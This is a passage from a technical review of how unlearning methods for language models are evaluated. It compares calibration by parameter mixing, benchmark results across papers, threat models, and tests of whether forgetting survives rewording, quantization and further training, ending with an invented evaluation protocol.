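Capping the loss did not preserve the models' performance. With plain ascent on the 10 per cent split and a cap of 1, Phi-1.5's held-out recall fell from 0.668 to 0.007. The caps were probably too high, since Wang and colleagues tried only whole numbers from 0 to 10. A cap of 0 prevents any forgetting, and a cap of 1 is more than ten times the initial loss of about 0.08 in their GradDiff run on the same split. It is harder to explain why GradDiff on that split kept a recall of 0.011 with a cap of 1 but 0.164 with no cap.

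Early stopping worked better but gave coarse control, because so much damage happens within a few steps. The 2024 records for Llama-2-7B allow a direct comparison between early stopping and mixing. The table pairs a stopped model and a mixed model with similar held-out recall. Each cell gives recall on the held-out data, then on the forget set.

| Run | Before unlearning | Stopped early | Mixed |
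|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, 1% | 0.914 / 0.874 | 0.783 / 0.454 | 0.787 / 0.124 |
| GradDiff, 1% | 0.914 / 0.874 | 0.797 / 0.463 | 0.799 / 0.031 |
| Plain ascent, 10% | 0.914 / 0.779 | 0.705 / 0.587 | 0.696 / 0.486 |
| GradDiff, 10% | 0.914 / 0.779 | 0.813 / 0.670 | 0.821 / 0.324 |

For about the same loss of held-out knowledge, the mixed models had forgotten much more. On Phi-1.5 the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Wang and colleagues preferred mixing because it gave the smoothest control and works with any unlearning method. It also takes less computation, since trying another value of $\alpha$ requires only a new average and a new test, whereas trying another cap requires a new training run.

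### Searching for the mixing factor

The 2025 version looks for the strongest unlearning that still keeps a share $\tau$ of the original held-out score:

$$\max\big\{\alpha:\;S(\theta_{\text{mix}})>\tau\,S(\theta_o)\big\}$$

where $S$ is extraction strength on the held-out data. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Held-out recall falls fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so they use a binary search, which halves the remaining range after every test.

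Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on held-out data and $\tau$ is 0.90, so the floor is 0.72. An invented search of five trials might go like this:

| Trial | $\alpha$ | Held-out score | Above the floor? | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | no | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.66 | no | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.77 | yes | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.73 | yes | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.21875 | 0.70 | no | 0.17 |

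When a value fails, the search moves halfway down towards the last value that passed, and when a value passes, it moves halfway up towards the last value that failed. The largest value to pass is 0.1875, so the method's calibrated forget score is 0.24.

The 2024 version instead tried ten evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, then ten more in the most promising interval. It also had more conditions. A model could lose at most 10 per cent of its exact and paraphrased scores on held-out data, and at most 50 per cent of its "similar" score on the forget set. The limit on the forget set was the check against gibberish.

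### The 2024 verdict

After calibration, the forget set was often almost as easy to extract as before unlearning:

| Model and split | Before unlearning | Plain ascent | KL variant | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.673 | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.078 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.788 | 0.756 | 0.573 | 0.289 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.413 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.874 | 0.205 | 0.251 | 0.062 |
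| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.769 | 0.501 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.480 |

Without calibration, all three methods scored 0.000 on every forget set. Wang and colleagues concluded that ascent-based methods forget strongly only by ruining the model, and that practical unlearning was still a long way off. GradDiff was the best of the three throughout, which they attributed to its retain term.

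Plain ascent's score of 0.781 on the last row is partly due to the spacing of the $\alpha$ grid. The chosen model had $\alpha=0.02$, so it was 98 per cent original, and its held-out recall was 0.875. At the next grid point, $\alpha=0.04$, held-out recall was 0.763, below the floor of 0.823, and forget recall was 0.637. Linear interpolation between the two points puts forget recall at about 0.72 when the model just meets the conditions, which is still only a very small amount of forgetting.

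### The 2025 verdict

For the revised version, Wang and colleagues tuned the weight on each method's retain term and added three methods: NPO, RMU and training the model to reply "I don't know". Each cell gives extraction strength after calibration, first on held-out data and then on the forget set.

| Method | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% |
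|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Plain ascent | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.10 |
| KL variant | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.28 |
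| "I don't know" | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| NPO | 0.44 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.75 |

On Llama-2-7B with the 10 per cent split, GradDiff now reached 0.098, compared with 0.370 for NPO and 0.753 for RMU. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed their view of the ascent variants. They wrote that, with a well-chosen retain weight, GradDiff and the KL variant could outperform many newer methods.

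The retain weight explains only part of the change. In 2024, calibrated GradDiff left 62 per cent of the original forget recall on this split. In 2025, it left 35 per cent with the same weight of 1, and 12 per cent with the recommended weight of 2. The drop from 62 to 35 per cent must come from other changes, such as larger batches, the new form of the score and the different conditions for calibration. The results for model size also differ between the two versions, with unlearning more effective on the smaller model in the first and harder there in the second.

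NPO did better on Phi-1.5 than the general verdict suggests. It had the lowest forget score on the 1 per cent split for both the original and the paraphrased questions, and it beat GradDiff on the original questions in all three splits. On Llama-2-7B with the 5 per cent split, it came within 0.02 of the KL variant. The NPO runs also included a KL retain term with a weight of 20, so the results are for NPO combined with regularization.

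Plain ascent had the lowest scores on the two larger Phi-1.5 splits. Wang and colleagues discount these because forgetting barely carried over to paraphrased questions. On the 5 per cent split, the paraphrased score fell only from 0.237 to 0.235, compared with 0.005 for GradDiff. The objection is fair, but the exact and paraphrased scores in a row may come from different models. In one GradDiff run on Llama-2-7B, the held-out score on paraphrased questions is still its original 0.5302, while the forget score on exact questions has fallen from 0.80 to 0.02. This suggests that $\alpha$ was set by a separate search for each kind of question.

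Wang and colleagues found the 5 per cent split harder to unlearn than the 10 per cent split, contrary to the usual belief that larger forget sets are harder. Scores on the paraphrased questions mostly support this finding, but on the original questions the forget score was higher for the 10 per cent split in eight of the twelve combinations of model and method.

### Temperature scaling and other tricks

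Once retention is fixed, a developer can test whether a small change to a method makes it forget more. Wang and colleagues tried five such changes on the KL variant: adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, scaling the temperature, and training on selected tokens. They recommended temperature scaling as a default.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $\chi$ before the softmax:

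$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\chi}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\chi}}$$

They applied temperature scaling only to the forget term, and $\chi=2$ mostly gave the best results. The push on the correct token's logit is then $(1-p_y)/2$, so it can't exceed one half. Ascent also spreads its upward push more evenly over the wrong tokens. If two of them have probabilities in the ratio 9 to 1, the scaled ratio is 3 to 1, so the gap between them widens more slowly. The push still doesn't fade, so temperature scaling moderates ascent but doesn't give it a stopping point.

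The evidence for scaling is mixed. It clearly helped on the original questions in two of the six cases. The forget score fell from 0.212 to 0.059 on Phi-1.5 with the 1 per cent split, and from 0.279 to 0.073 on Llama-2-7B with the 10 per cent split. Wang and colleagues cite the Llama-2-7B result as an example of scaling's effectiveness on hard tasks. But held-out recall there was 0.777 without scaling and 0.685 with it, well below the floor of 0.745, so some of the extra forgetting came from weaker calibration. On Phi-1.5 with the 5 per cent split, the forget score worsened from 0.377 to 0.518. Paraphrased scores improved in five of the six cases, but on Llama-2-7B the held-out scores were again below the floor.

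The evidence better supports making fewer passes through the forget set and then mixing. On Llama-2-7B with the 5 per cent split, making three passes instead of five lowered the forget score from 0.095 to 0.005 and raised held-out recall from 0.721 to 0.750. On the 10 per cent split, a single pass lowered the forget score from 0.279 to 0.216 with almost the same held-out recall. Early stopping was weaker for calibrating a model, but it seems to produce a better model to mix.

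Training on selected tokens was unreliable. On Llama-2-7B with the 1 per cent split, it raised the forget score from 0.05 to 0.61. The description of the method is also inconsistent. In the text, the method selects the tokens with the largest losses, which ascent has already suppressed, but in the formula it selects those with the smallest.

### Were the models really equal?

The comparison is fair only if every model keeps about the same amount of held-out knowledge. The stated minimum scores are $0.95\times0.4433=0.421$ for Phi-1.5 and $0.90\times0.8277=0.745$ for Llama-2-7B. Thirteen of the 36 calibrated held-out scores on the original questions fall below these minimums. The lowest Llama-2-7B score is 0.7015, or 85 per cent of the original, for plain ascent with the 10 per cent split. RMU kept 95 per cent on the same split.

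The published search procedure is a likely explanation, because it returns the last value of $\alpha$ it tried, whether or not that value passed. In the invented search, it would return 0.21875 instead of 0.1875 and report a forget score of 0.17 instead of 0.24. The size of the error depends on the number of trials, which Wang and colleagues do not state. After five trials, the last step is about 0.03. In the 2024 record of plain ascent on the same model and split, a step of 0.02 lowered held-out recall from 0.875 to 0.763, so shortfalls of this size are plausible. The procedure may not explain every case, because held-out recall does not always fall steadily as $\alpha$ rises. It can't explain four NPO tuning runs on Llama-2-7B that scored 0.0000 throughout, since a small enough $\alpha$ should give nearly the original model. Those runs probably failed altogether.

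These errors make plain ascent look better than it is on the 10 per cent split with both models. They don't undermine GradDiff's score of 0.098, because that model's held-out recall was 0.777, well above the floor.

The 2024 results also have problems. Plain ascent on Llama-2-7B with the 5 per cent split scores 0.803, slightly below the floor of 0.823. For GradDiff on Phi-1.5 with the 10 per cent split and a mixing factor of $\alpha=0.1$, held-out recall is 0.741 in one table and 0.647 in another.

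### Sensitivity to the retain weight

GradDiff's best result depends on one setting. These are its calibrated forget scores on Llama-2-7B for all the retain weights that Wang and colleagues tried:

| Retain weight | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

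Very large weights clearly prevent forgetting. At weights below 50, the scores on the 10 per cent split follow no clear trend, apart from one very low value at a weight of 2. With a weight of 4, GradDiff would have been only slightly ahead of NPO on this split, but it would have had the lowest score of any method on the 5 per cent split.

Wang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs, so the low value could be luck. They also chose the weights on the same data they used for the final comparison, which favors methods with more settings to try. They limited this effect by recommending a single weight for both models and all splits. Plain ascent had no retain weight to tune, while RMU had 21 combinations of layer and scale, but the RMU result in the table for Llama-2-7B is not from the best of them. On the 10 per cent split, a larger scale in the same layer gave a forget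 score of 0.65, compared with the reported 0.75, and kept held-out recall above the floor.

### Sensitivity to the required share

A developer who can accept more damage would choose a lower $\tau$. Wang and colleagues tested 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the 5 per cent split and reported that the ranking of methods did not change. That is roughly true for Phi-1.5, where plain ascent, GradDiff and the KL variant took the first three places each time. It is not true for Llama-2-7B:

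| Method | $\tau=0.4$ | $\tau=0.6$ | $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL variant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Plain ascent | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

As $\tau$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, plain ascent drops from third place to last and NPO moves from fourth to second. NPO's forget score improves as the condition becomes stricter, which should be impossible if each search finds the model with the best forget score that $\tau$ allows. At $\tau=0.6$, NPO had a held-out score of 0.64, while the other methods had 0.47 to 0.49, so NPO had room to forget more and that test did not compare the methods at equal retained performance.

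In this test, the calibrated Phi-1.5 models have held-out scores of 0.52 to 0.57 at $\tau=0.9$, higher than the original model's stated 0.44. Scores at all three levels would fit an original score of about 0.6, so these results may come from a different starting model.

### What mixing measures

A developer who unlearns with plain ascent wouldn't normally end up with a model that is 98 per cent original. At such a small $\alpha$, calibration measures whether the overall change in the parameters points in a direction that reduces forget recall much more than held-out recall. If a run continued long after the model had collapsed, much of that change is damage from the later steps. The calibrated score therefore applies to a particular run of a method, and the gain from stopping the KL variant after three passes shows how much the length of the run matters.

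Mixing may also suit some methods better than others, because a model with parameters halfway between those of two models need not behave halfway between them. Wang and colleagues showed that both scores decline smoothly for plain ascent, GradDiff, NPO and training to reply "I don't know". They did not show this for RMU, which works by redirecting internal activations. RMU's low ranking in the comparison could reflect how it responds to mixing as well as how it unlearns.

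An alternative is to adjust each method's own settings until its held-out score reaches the floor. Wang and colleagues rejected this because small changes in those settings had large and irregular effects, which their tuning results support, and because each attempt requires another unlearning run. Wang and colleagues also suggest that developers could use mixed models, even after plain ascent. If they do, the calibrated score describes the model that users would get.

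The 2025 version no longer checks whether answers about forgotten material are coherent, so a model that answers those questions with gibberish can win the comparison. In the 2024 results for ascent methods, the check affected only one choice, GradDiff on Phi-1.5 with the 1 per cent split. Without it, the search could have chosen a model with a forget score of 0.033 instead of 0.078, but with a "similar" score that had fallen by 59 per cent.

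### Matched comparison in later work

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) has the same first author as the framework paper, Qizhou Wang. It uses calibration to tune RMU, and its scores for the 1 per cent split match those in the framework paper, so it does not independently confirm them.

In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list calibration by mixing as an existing unlearning method and object that it restores retained knowledge only by giving up some of the forgetting. This is a drawback for a developer choosing a method, but an evaluator makes the trade deliberately, because the comparison measures the forgetting that remains.

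Their alternative prevents the damage during training. At each step, they compare the gradient of the unlearning loss, $g_u$, with the gradient of the retain loss, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-\langle g_u,g_r\rangle,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_u=(-0.6,0.8)$, the corrected gradient is $(0,0.8)$. A small step against it leaves the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation. This protection depends on how accurately $g_r$ is estimated from small batches of retained examples.

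Other recent papers report forgetting and retention side by side without matching them. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a related projection to eight existing methods. This sometimes improves both forgetting and retention, which makes calibration unnecessary. With SimNPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 5 per cent TOFU split, extraction strength rose from 0.607 to 0.798 on the retain set and fell from 0.247 to 0.109 on the forget set. With NPO on the 10 per cent split, it rose on both, from 0.139 to 0.194 on the retain set and from 0.060 to 0.070 on the forget set, so whether the projection helped depends on how one weighs retention against forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports forget quality and utility separately. It describes its method's retention as "competitive or superior", and the same difficulty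 can arise wherever retention is only competitive.

The results in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* also suggest that equal retention leaves open whether a lower forget score means better unlearning. On the 10 per cent split, the same 3-billion-parameter model had a forget score of 0.033 after GradDiff with the projection and 0.040 after UNDIAL with the projection. Its score before any training on TOFU was 0.067, so both methods had pushed recall below that of a model that had never seen the invented authors. Under calibration as Wang and colleagues define it, the lower score would still rank as better, even though the difference between the two scores can no longer reflect how much knowledge of the authors remains.

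## What an assessment of real-world utility would require

For a company that offers a language model, utility means that users get correct answers, readable text, and sensible behavior when a question touches on something the model has unlearned. Research papers mostly measure something narrower. On TOFU, utility is an average over questions about invented authors, real authors and world facts. In work on hazardous knowledge it is often just the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Wang and colleagues put "real-world utility" in the title of their 2024 paper, but they too measured it on TOFU's invented authors.

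### What high scores on invented authors leave out

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year. They found that 82 per cent tested models on one set of questions about forgotten material and a separate set about retained material, and that 31 per cent used TOFU or WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They argue that a method can score well on separate sets merely by telling the two kinds of question apart, which is much harder with the questions real users ask.

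One simple test puts two TOFU questions in the same prompt. They ask for an author born in Astana in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, who should be forgotten) and an author born in Accra in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, who should be retained). A retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and then corrupts them. It left this prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors.

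On the 10 per cent split, both methods did much worse on retained questions when these were paired with a forgotten one. Plain gradient ascent, after a single pass through the forget set, scored about the same either way, though its overall score was lower than the other two methods' scores on retained questions alone. The usual test therefore misses an advantage of gradient ascent. The experiment did not include GradDiff or NPO, so it doesn't show how they would perform.

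To test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts to be forgotten. This should not lower accuracy, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. A model unlearned with RMU had kept nearly all of its accuracy on the unchanged questions, but it lost about 28 points on the changed ones and fell close to chance. An operator might accept such caution on questions about viruses, but the irrelevant term caused errors on questions about other subjects.

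They also show that a method can easily exploit the test. Every TOFU question or answer contains the author's name, so they wrote a filter that searches for the names of forgotten authors and substitutes a refusal. Without changing the model, the filter scored 100 per cent on the two smaller splits and 99.7 per cent on the forgotten questions of the largest. ECO's classifier relied on a line that the testing software adds above each question. The line often contained the word "college" for retained questions and never for forgotten ones. Without that line, the classifier's accuracy was 37 per cent, worse than guessing.

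A name filter may be a reasonable safeguard if a company runs the model on its own servers, but it is useless if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the filter. Thaker and colleagues therefore want every unlearning paper to state a threat model that specifies who the attacker is and whether they can send unusual prompts, read the weights, train the model further or compare it with earlier versions.

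### How benchmark builders have replied

The people who built these benchmarks warned against relying on them alone. Thaker and colleagues object that most users ignore these warnings, and they cite Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper as one of four examples.

Dorna and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They acknowledge that their framework, OpenUnlearning, has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it supports, that these benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and forget in practice, and that the field needs more realistic tests that are still controlled. They also fixed some problems. TOFU tests models on the same questions it trains them on, so they test on paraphrases instead. They also generated new invented authors to provide unseen text for membership inference tests.

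Their ranking of eight unlearning methods shows a problem that better questions would not solve. They tried 27 settings for each method on TOFU and combined three scores with a harmonic mean. One of these, the privacy score, measures how closely the model matches a retrained one on membership inference. The last column below excludes it.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
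|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last of the eight methods when the privacy score is included and first when it is left out. Without privacy, the retrained model scores 0.47, the harmonic mean of its two remaining scores. (The published table repeats 0.58, which is the harmonic mean of all three.) At 0.47, the retrained model would rank behind six of the eight methods even though it has forgotten exactly the right amount, so the ranking without privacy rewards excessive unlearning.

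GradDiff's last place may partly reflect how Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings. They considered only forgetting and utility, because a developer would not normally have a retrained model to compare with. This favors settings that unlearn too much, so GradDiff might have scored better on privacy with gentler ones.

### Averages and floors

Averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, whereas a floor rules out any model that scores below a fixed level, whatever its other scores. *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, an unlearning competition that Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe, used both. Its 24 teams had to make OLMo models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters forget invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams submitted code instead of models, and the organizers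 ran it on data that no team had seen.

The final score was the average of three numbers. One combined twelve measures of forgetting and retention in a harmonic mean. Another came from a membership inference test and was highest when the test could not tell forgotten texts from unseen ones:

$$1-2\,|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5|$$

The last was accuracy on MMLU. For the larger model, the organizers also rejected any entry with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, which is 75 per cent of the original 0.494. They wanted to exclude methods that ruin the model, and they named gradient ascent as an example.

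The table shows three actual entries and one hypothetical model that answers every prompt with gibberish.

| Model | Forgetting and retention | Membership inference | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (rejected) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| Gibberish (hypothetical) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (fourth) | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |

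Without the floor, SHA256 would have won with a model that scored close to random guessing on MMLU, and the gibberish model would have finished ahead of Mr. Snuffleupagus. The gibberish model retains nothing, but it gets full marks for membership inference because it treats forgotten and unseen texts alike, and it answers a quarter of the multiple-choice questions correctly by chance.

The floor was still lenient, because guessing scores 0.25 and a model with an accuracy of 0.371 has therefore lost half of what it knew beyond chance. The entries' MMLU scores formed one cluster above the floor and one below it. Teams could aim for the floor because they knew the test, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning just before their models fell below it. The winning model, which used GradDiff with low-rank adapters, scored only 0.49 on completing the stories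 it should have retained, and it reportedly produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for forgetting as well. A method passes if it achieves more than 80 per cent of a reference method's forgetting and lowers MMLU accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. The reference is RMU for hazardous knowledge and gradient ascent for the Harry Potter books. The CALIBURN method is itself a form of gradient ascent, in which the push on a token weakens as the token becomes less likely.

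Gradient ascent is a poor reference for unlearning because it reduced knowledge of the books to zero by ruining the model, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 60.45 to 24.87. A model retrained without the books could probably still answer some of the questions, because Wikipedia also covers the books.

A method can fail a pass mark and still have a higher overall score than one that passes. On the Harry Potter task, an ascent method called WGA failed because it scored 50.40 on MMLU, just below the minimum of 51.38. SimNPO passed with 51.84 and CALIBURN with 52.17. Yet WGA's overall score is higher than SimNPO's, about 28 to 24, because the overall score adds the gain in forgetting to the change in MMLU accuracy. If the permitted loss of MMLU accuracy had been 10 per cent instead of 15, no method that trains only on the forget set would have passed both marks. At 17 per cent, WGA would have passed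 too. Because the results are so close, the permitted loss determines which methods pass. An evaluator should therefore set it before seeing any results.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, compared ten methods on models that handle both images and text, but set no minimum level of utility. For each method, they chose the version with the best average of forgetting and utility, using the same data on which they reported results. The overall score also includes robustness to attacks.

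| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 |

Gradient ascent has a higher average score than SMFA, a method that edits the weights arithmetically, despite having less than half of SMFA's utility. It is also the most robust of the ten methods, probably because a model that can hardly answer anything gives attackers little to recover. A harmonic mean would reverse the order, with 0.17 for gradient ascent and 0.32 for SMFA, but requiring models to keep even half their original utility would rule out both methods. Chen and colleagues warn that the average can hide a weakness and advise reading it alongside the scores that make it up.

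A more basic problem is that the forgetting score barely differs between the reference models. It is 0.687 for a model that has forgotten nothing and 0.696 for one that never saw the forget set. This difference of 0.009 makes correct unlearning very hard to recognize, and a score well above 0.696 may indicate excessive unlearning.

### What a floor has to cover

An assessment of real-world utility needs more than MMLU. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Phi-3-Mini unlearn facts about ten famous people. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.4 to 57.2, so it would have passed both the SemEval floor and the CALIBURN mark. But it answered at most 2 per cent of the retained questions correctly. When another language model compared replies to ordinary requests, the unlearned model's win rate against the original was 0.01, where 0.5 means equal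 quality.

An assessment therefore needs a separate minimum standard for written answers. Singh and colleagues measure both the win rate and how repetitive the text is, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. On the same task, a model trained to prefer refusals produced text as varied as the original model's, but its win rate was 0.20.

The retained questions should also lie at several distances from the forget set. In earlier experiments on DUSK, gradient ascent destroyed almost half of the facts that appeared in both the forgotten and the retained documents, while scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Each distance needs its own minimum score, because distant questions usually suffer least and including them in an average could hide damage close to the forget set.

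### Forgetting that survives rewording, compression and training

Singh and colleagues built a test from real facts that models learn in pretraining, on subjects such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They ask about each fact in 15 wordings, then repeat all 15 with three retained questions and answers placed in front. The model counts as remembering the fact if any of the 30 replies is correct. Compared with asking once, this method raised measured knowledge by 31 points for the original Llama-3.2-3B and by up to 43 points for unlearned models.

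The stricter test can count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model that never learned a fact has a 1 per cent chance of guessing it on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 30 attempts 26 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and dates and names are hard to guess, so the actual rate should be much lower. Measuring that rate requires giving the same 30 prompts to a model retrained without the fact, and for facts from pretraining there usually isn't one.

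They then trained the unlearned models further on either unrelated text or the retained questions, neither of which contains the forgotten facts. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts that the 30-prompt test still found in each model. The figure for the original model was 76%.

| Method | Win rate | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
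| GradDiff | 0.22 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| RMU | 0.37 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0.48 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff damaged the model's writing but left most of the knowledge in place. Its score of 2 per cent would pass almost any test of forgetting, yet an ordinary customer could accidentally undo the forgetting while adapting the model to another task.

JensUn, proposed by Singh and colleagues, trains the model to reply "No idea" and measures the distance from that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. When the refusal token has a probability of only 0.01, the absolute gradients on the logits sum to about 0.05, compared with 1.98 for the ordinary loss. JensUn's early updates are therefore small, whereas those of gradient ascent grow as training continues. The evidence for JensUn's durability comes from its inventors'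 own tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Companies often compress models before release by quantization, which rounds their parameters. If unlearning moved a parameter by less than the rounding step, rounding can undo the change. This fits an observation Dorna and colleagues cite, that quantization undoes unlearning most effectively after training with low learning rates. The calibrated models of Wang and colleagues, some of which were 98 per cent original, should be particularly vulnerable, but Wang and colleagues did not test them after quantization. JensUn's unlearning survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization.

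The test must use the exact model that will be deployed, including its compression, system prompt and surrounding software. KnowUnDo's tests showed that an ordinary system prompt could turn some of a GradDiff model's answers into nonsense. Later, in the SemEval competition, a programming error ended one team's run on the larger model early and gave it a low score. After a correction, the team came third on the smaller model.

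### Successive requests and repeated runs

Deletion requests arrive over months, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Evidence on the effect of successive rounds is thin and mixed. Jang and colleagues damaged the model less by unlearning 128 passages in four successive batches of 32 than by unlearning them all at once. In the MUSE evaluation, however, the methods tested could not cope well with successive requests. Singh and colleagues raised the number of people to forget from 10 to 20, but unlearned all 20 at once. JensUn preserved the model equally well, but the share of targeted facts that the model still answered correctly on direct questions rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent. The comparisons by Dorna and colleagues, Ramakrishna and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each use a single request.

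A series of releases also creates a privacy risk that no single test can reveal. Someone who keeps the old version can give it and the new one the same prompts and look for answers that changed.

Each test should be run several times with different random seeds. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B three times, and the results varied so widely that the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the average retained score covers the entire range from 0 to 1. The average of a few such runs is a poor guide to the model a company would release, so the minimum acceptable score should apply to the worst run.

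### One protocol from start to verdict

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on profiles of 2,000 people and plans to publish the weights. Forty people ask for their data to be deleted, in groups of ten, and the company wants to know whether it can rely on unlearning for these and later requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

It begins by writing down the threat model. Anyone will be able to download the weights, compress them and train them further, so the forgetting must survive all of this. The company then fixes its marks:

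- Knowledge of the forgotten facts must be within 5 percentage points of a retrained model's, above or below, on the 30-prompt test.
- Accuracy on each group of retained facts must be at least 95 per cent of the retrained model's.
- MMLU accuracy must keep at least 95 per cent of its margin above chance. The original scores 62, so the minimum is $25+0.95\times37=60.2$.
- The win rate against the original model must be at least 0.45.

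A separate team writes the final questions and keeps them sealed. The developers tune on other questions with other wordings. The company repeats the fine-tuning without the data on the 40 people to produce a retrained model. The developers submit candidate A, a long GradDiff run, and candidate B, a shorter run mixed with the original model. Each handles the four batches in sequence, and the company repeats the sequence with five random seeds. The table shows the worst result for each test.

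| Test | Retrained | Mark | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts known, % | 8 | 3 to 13 | 1 | 11 |
| The same in 4-bit form, % | 8 | 3 to 13 | 2 | 12 |
| The same after unrelated training, % | 9 | 4 to 14 | 46 | 24 |
| Facts about colleagues and relatives, % | 85 | at least 81 | 58 | 82 |
| Facts about other people, % | 90 | at least 86 | 81 | 88 |
| MMLU, % | 62 | at least 60.2 | 61 | 62 |
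| Win rate | 0.50 | at least 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

A fails every test except MMLU, even though its average of forgetting and MMLU is higher than B's, at $(99+61)/2=80$ against $(89+62)/2=75.5$. It retains too little information about the forgotten people at first, which could reveal their deletion, and recovers too much after further training.

B passes six of the seven tests but fails the one on further training, where 24 per cent is well above the limit of 14. The company therefore cannot publish B's weights. If it instead kept the model on its own servers and did not let customers train it, that test would no longer apply and B would pass. The company would have to decide this when it wrote the threat model, before seeing the result.

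In either case, the company already has a better model for these 40 people, because it can release the retrained one. The trial matters for later requests. If B had passed, the company could have used the same method for new requests between scheduled retrainings.

### Where the requirements conflict

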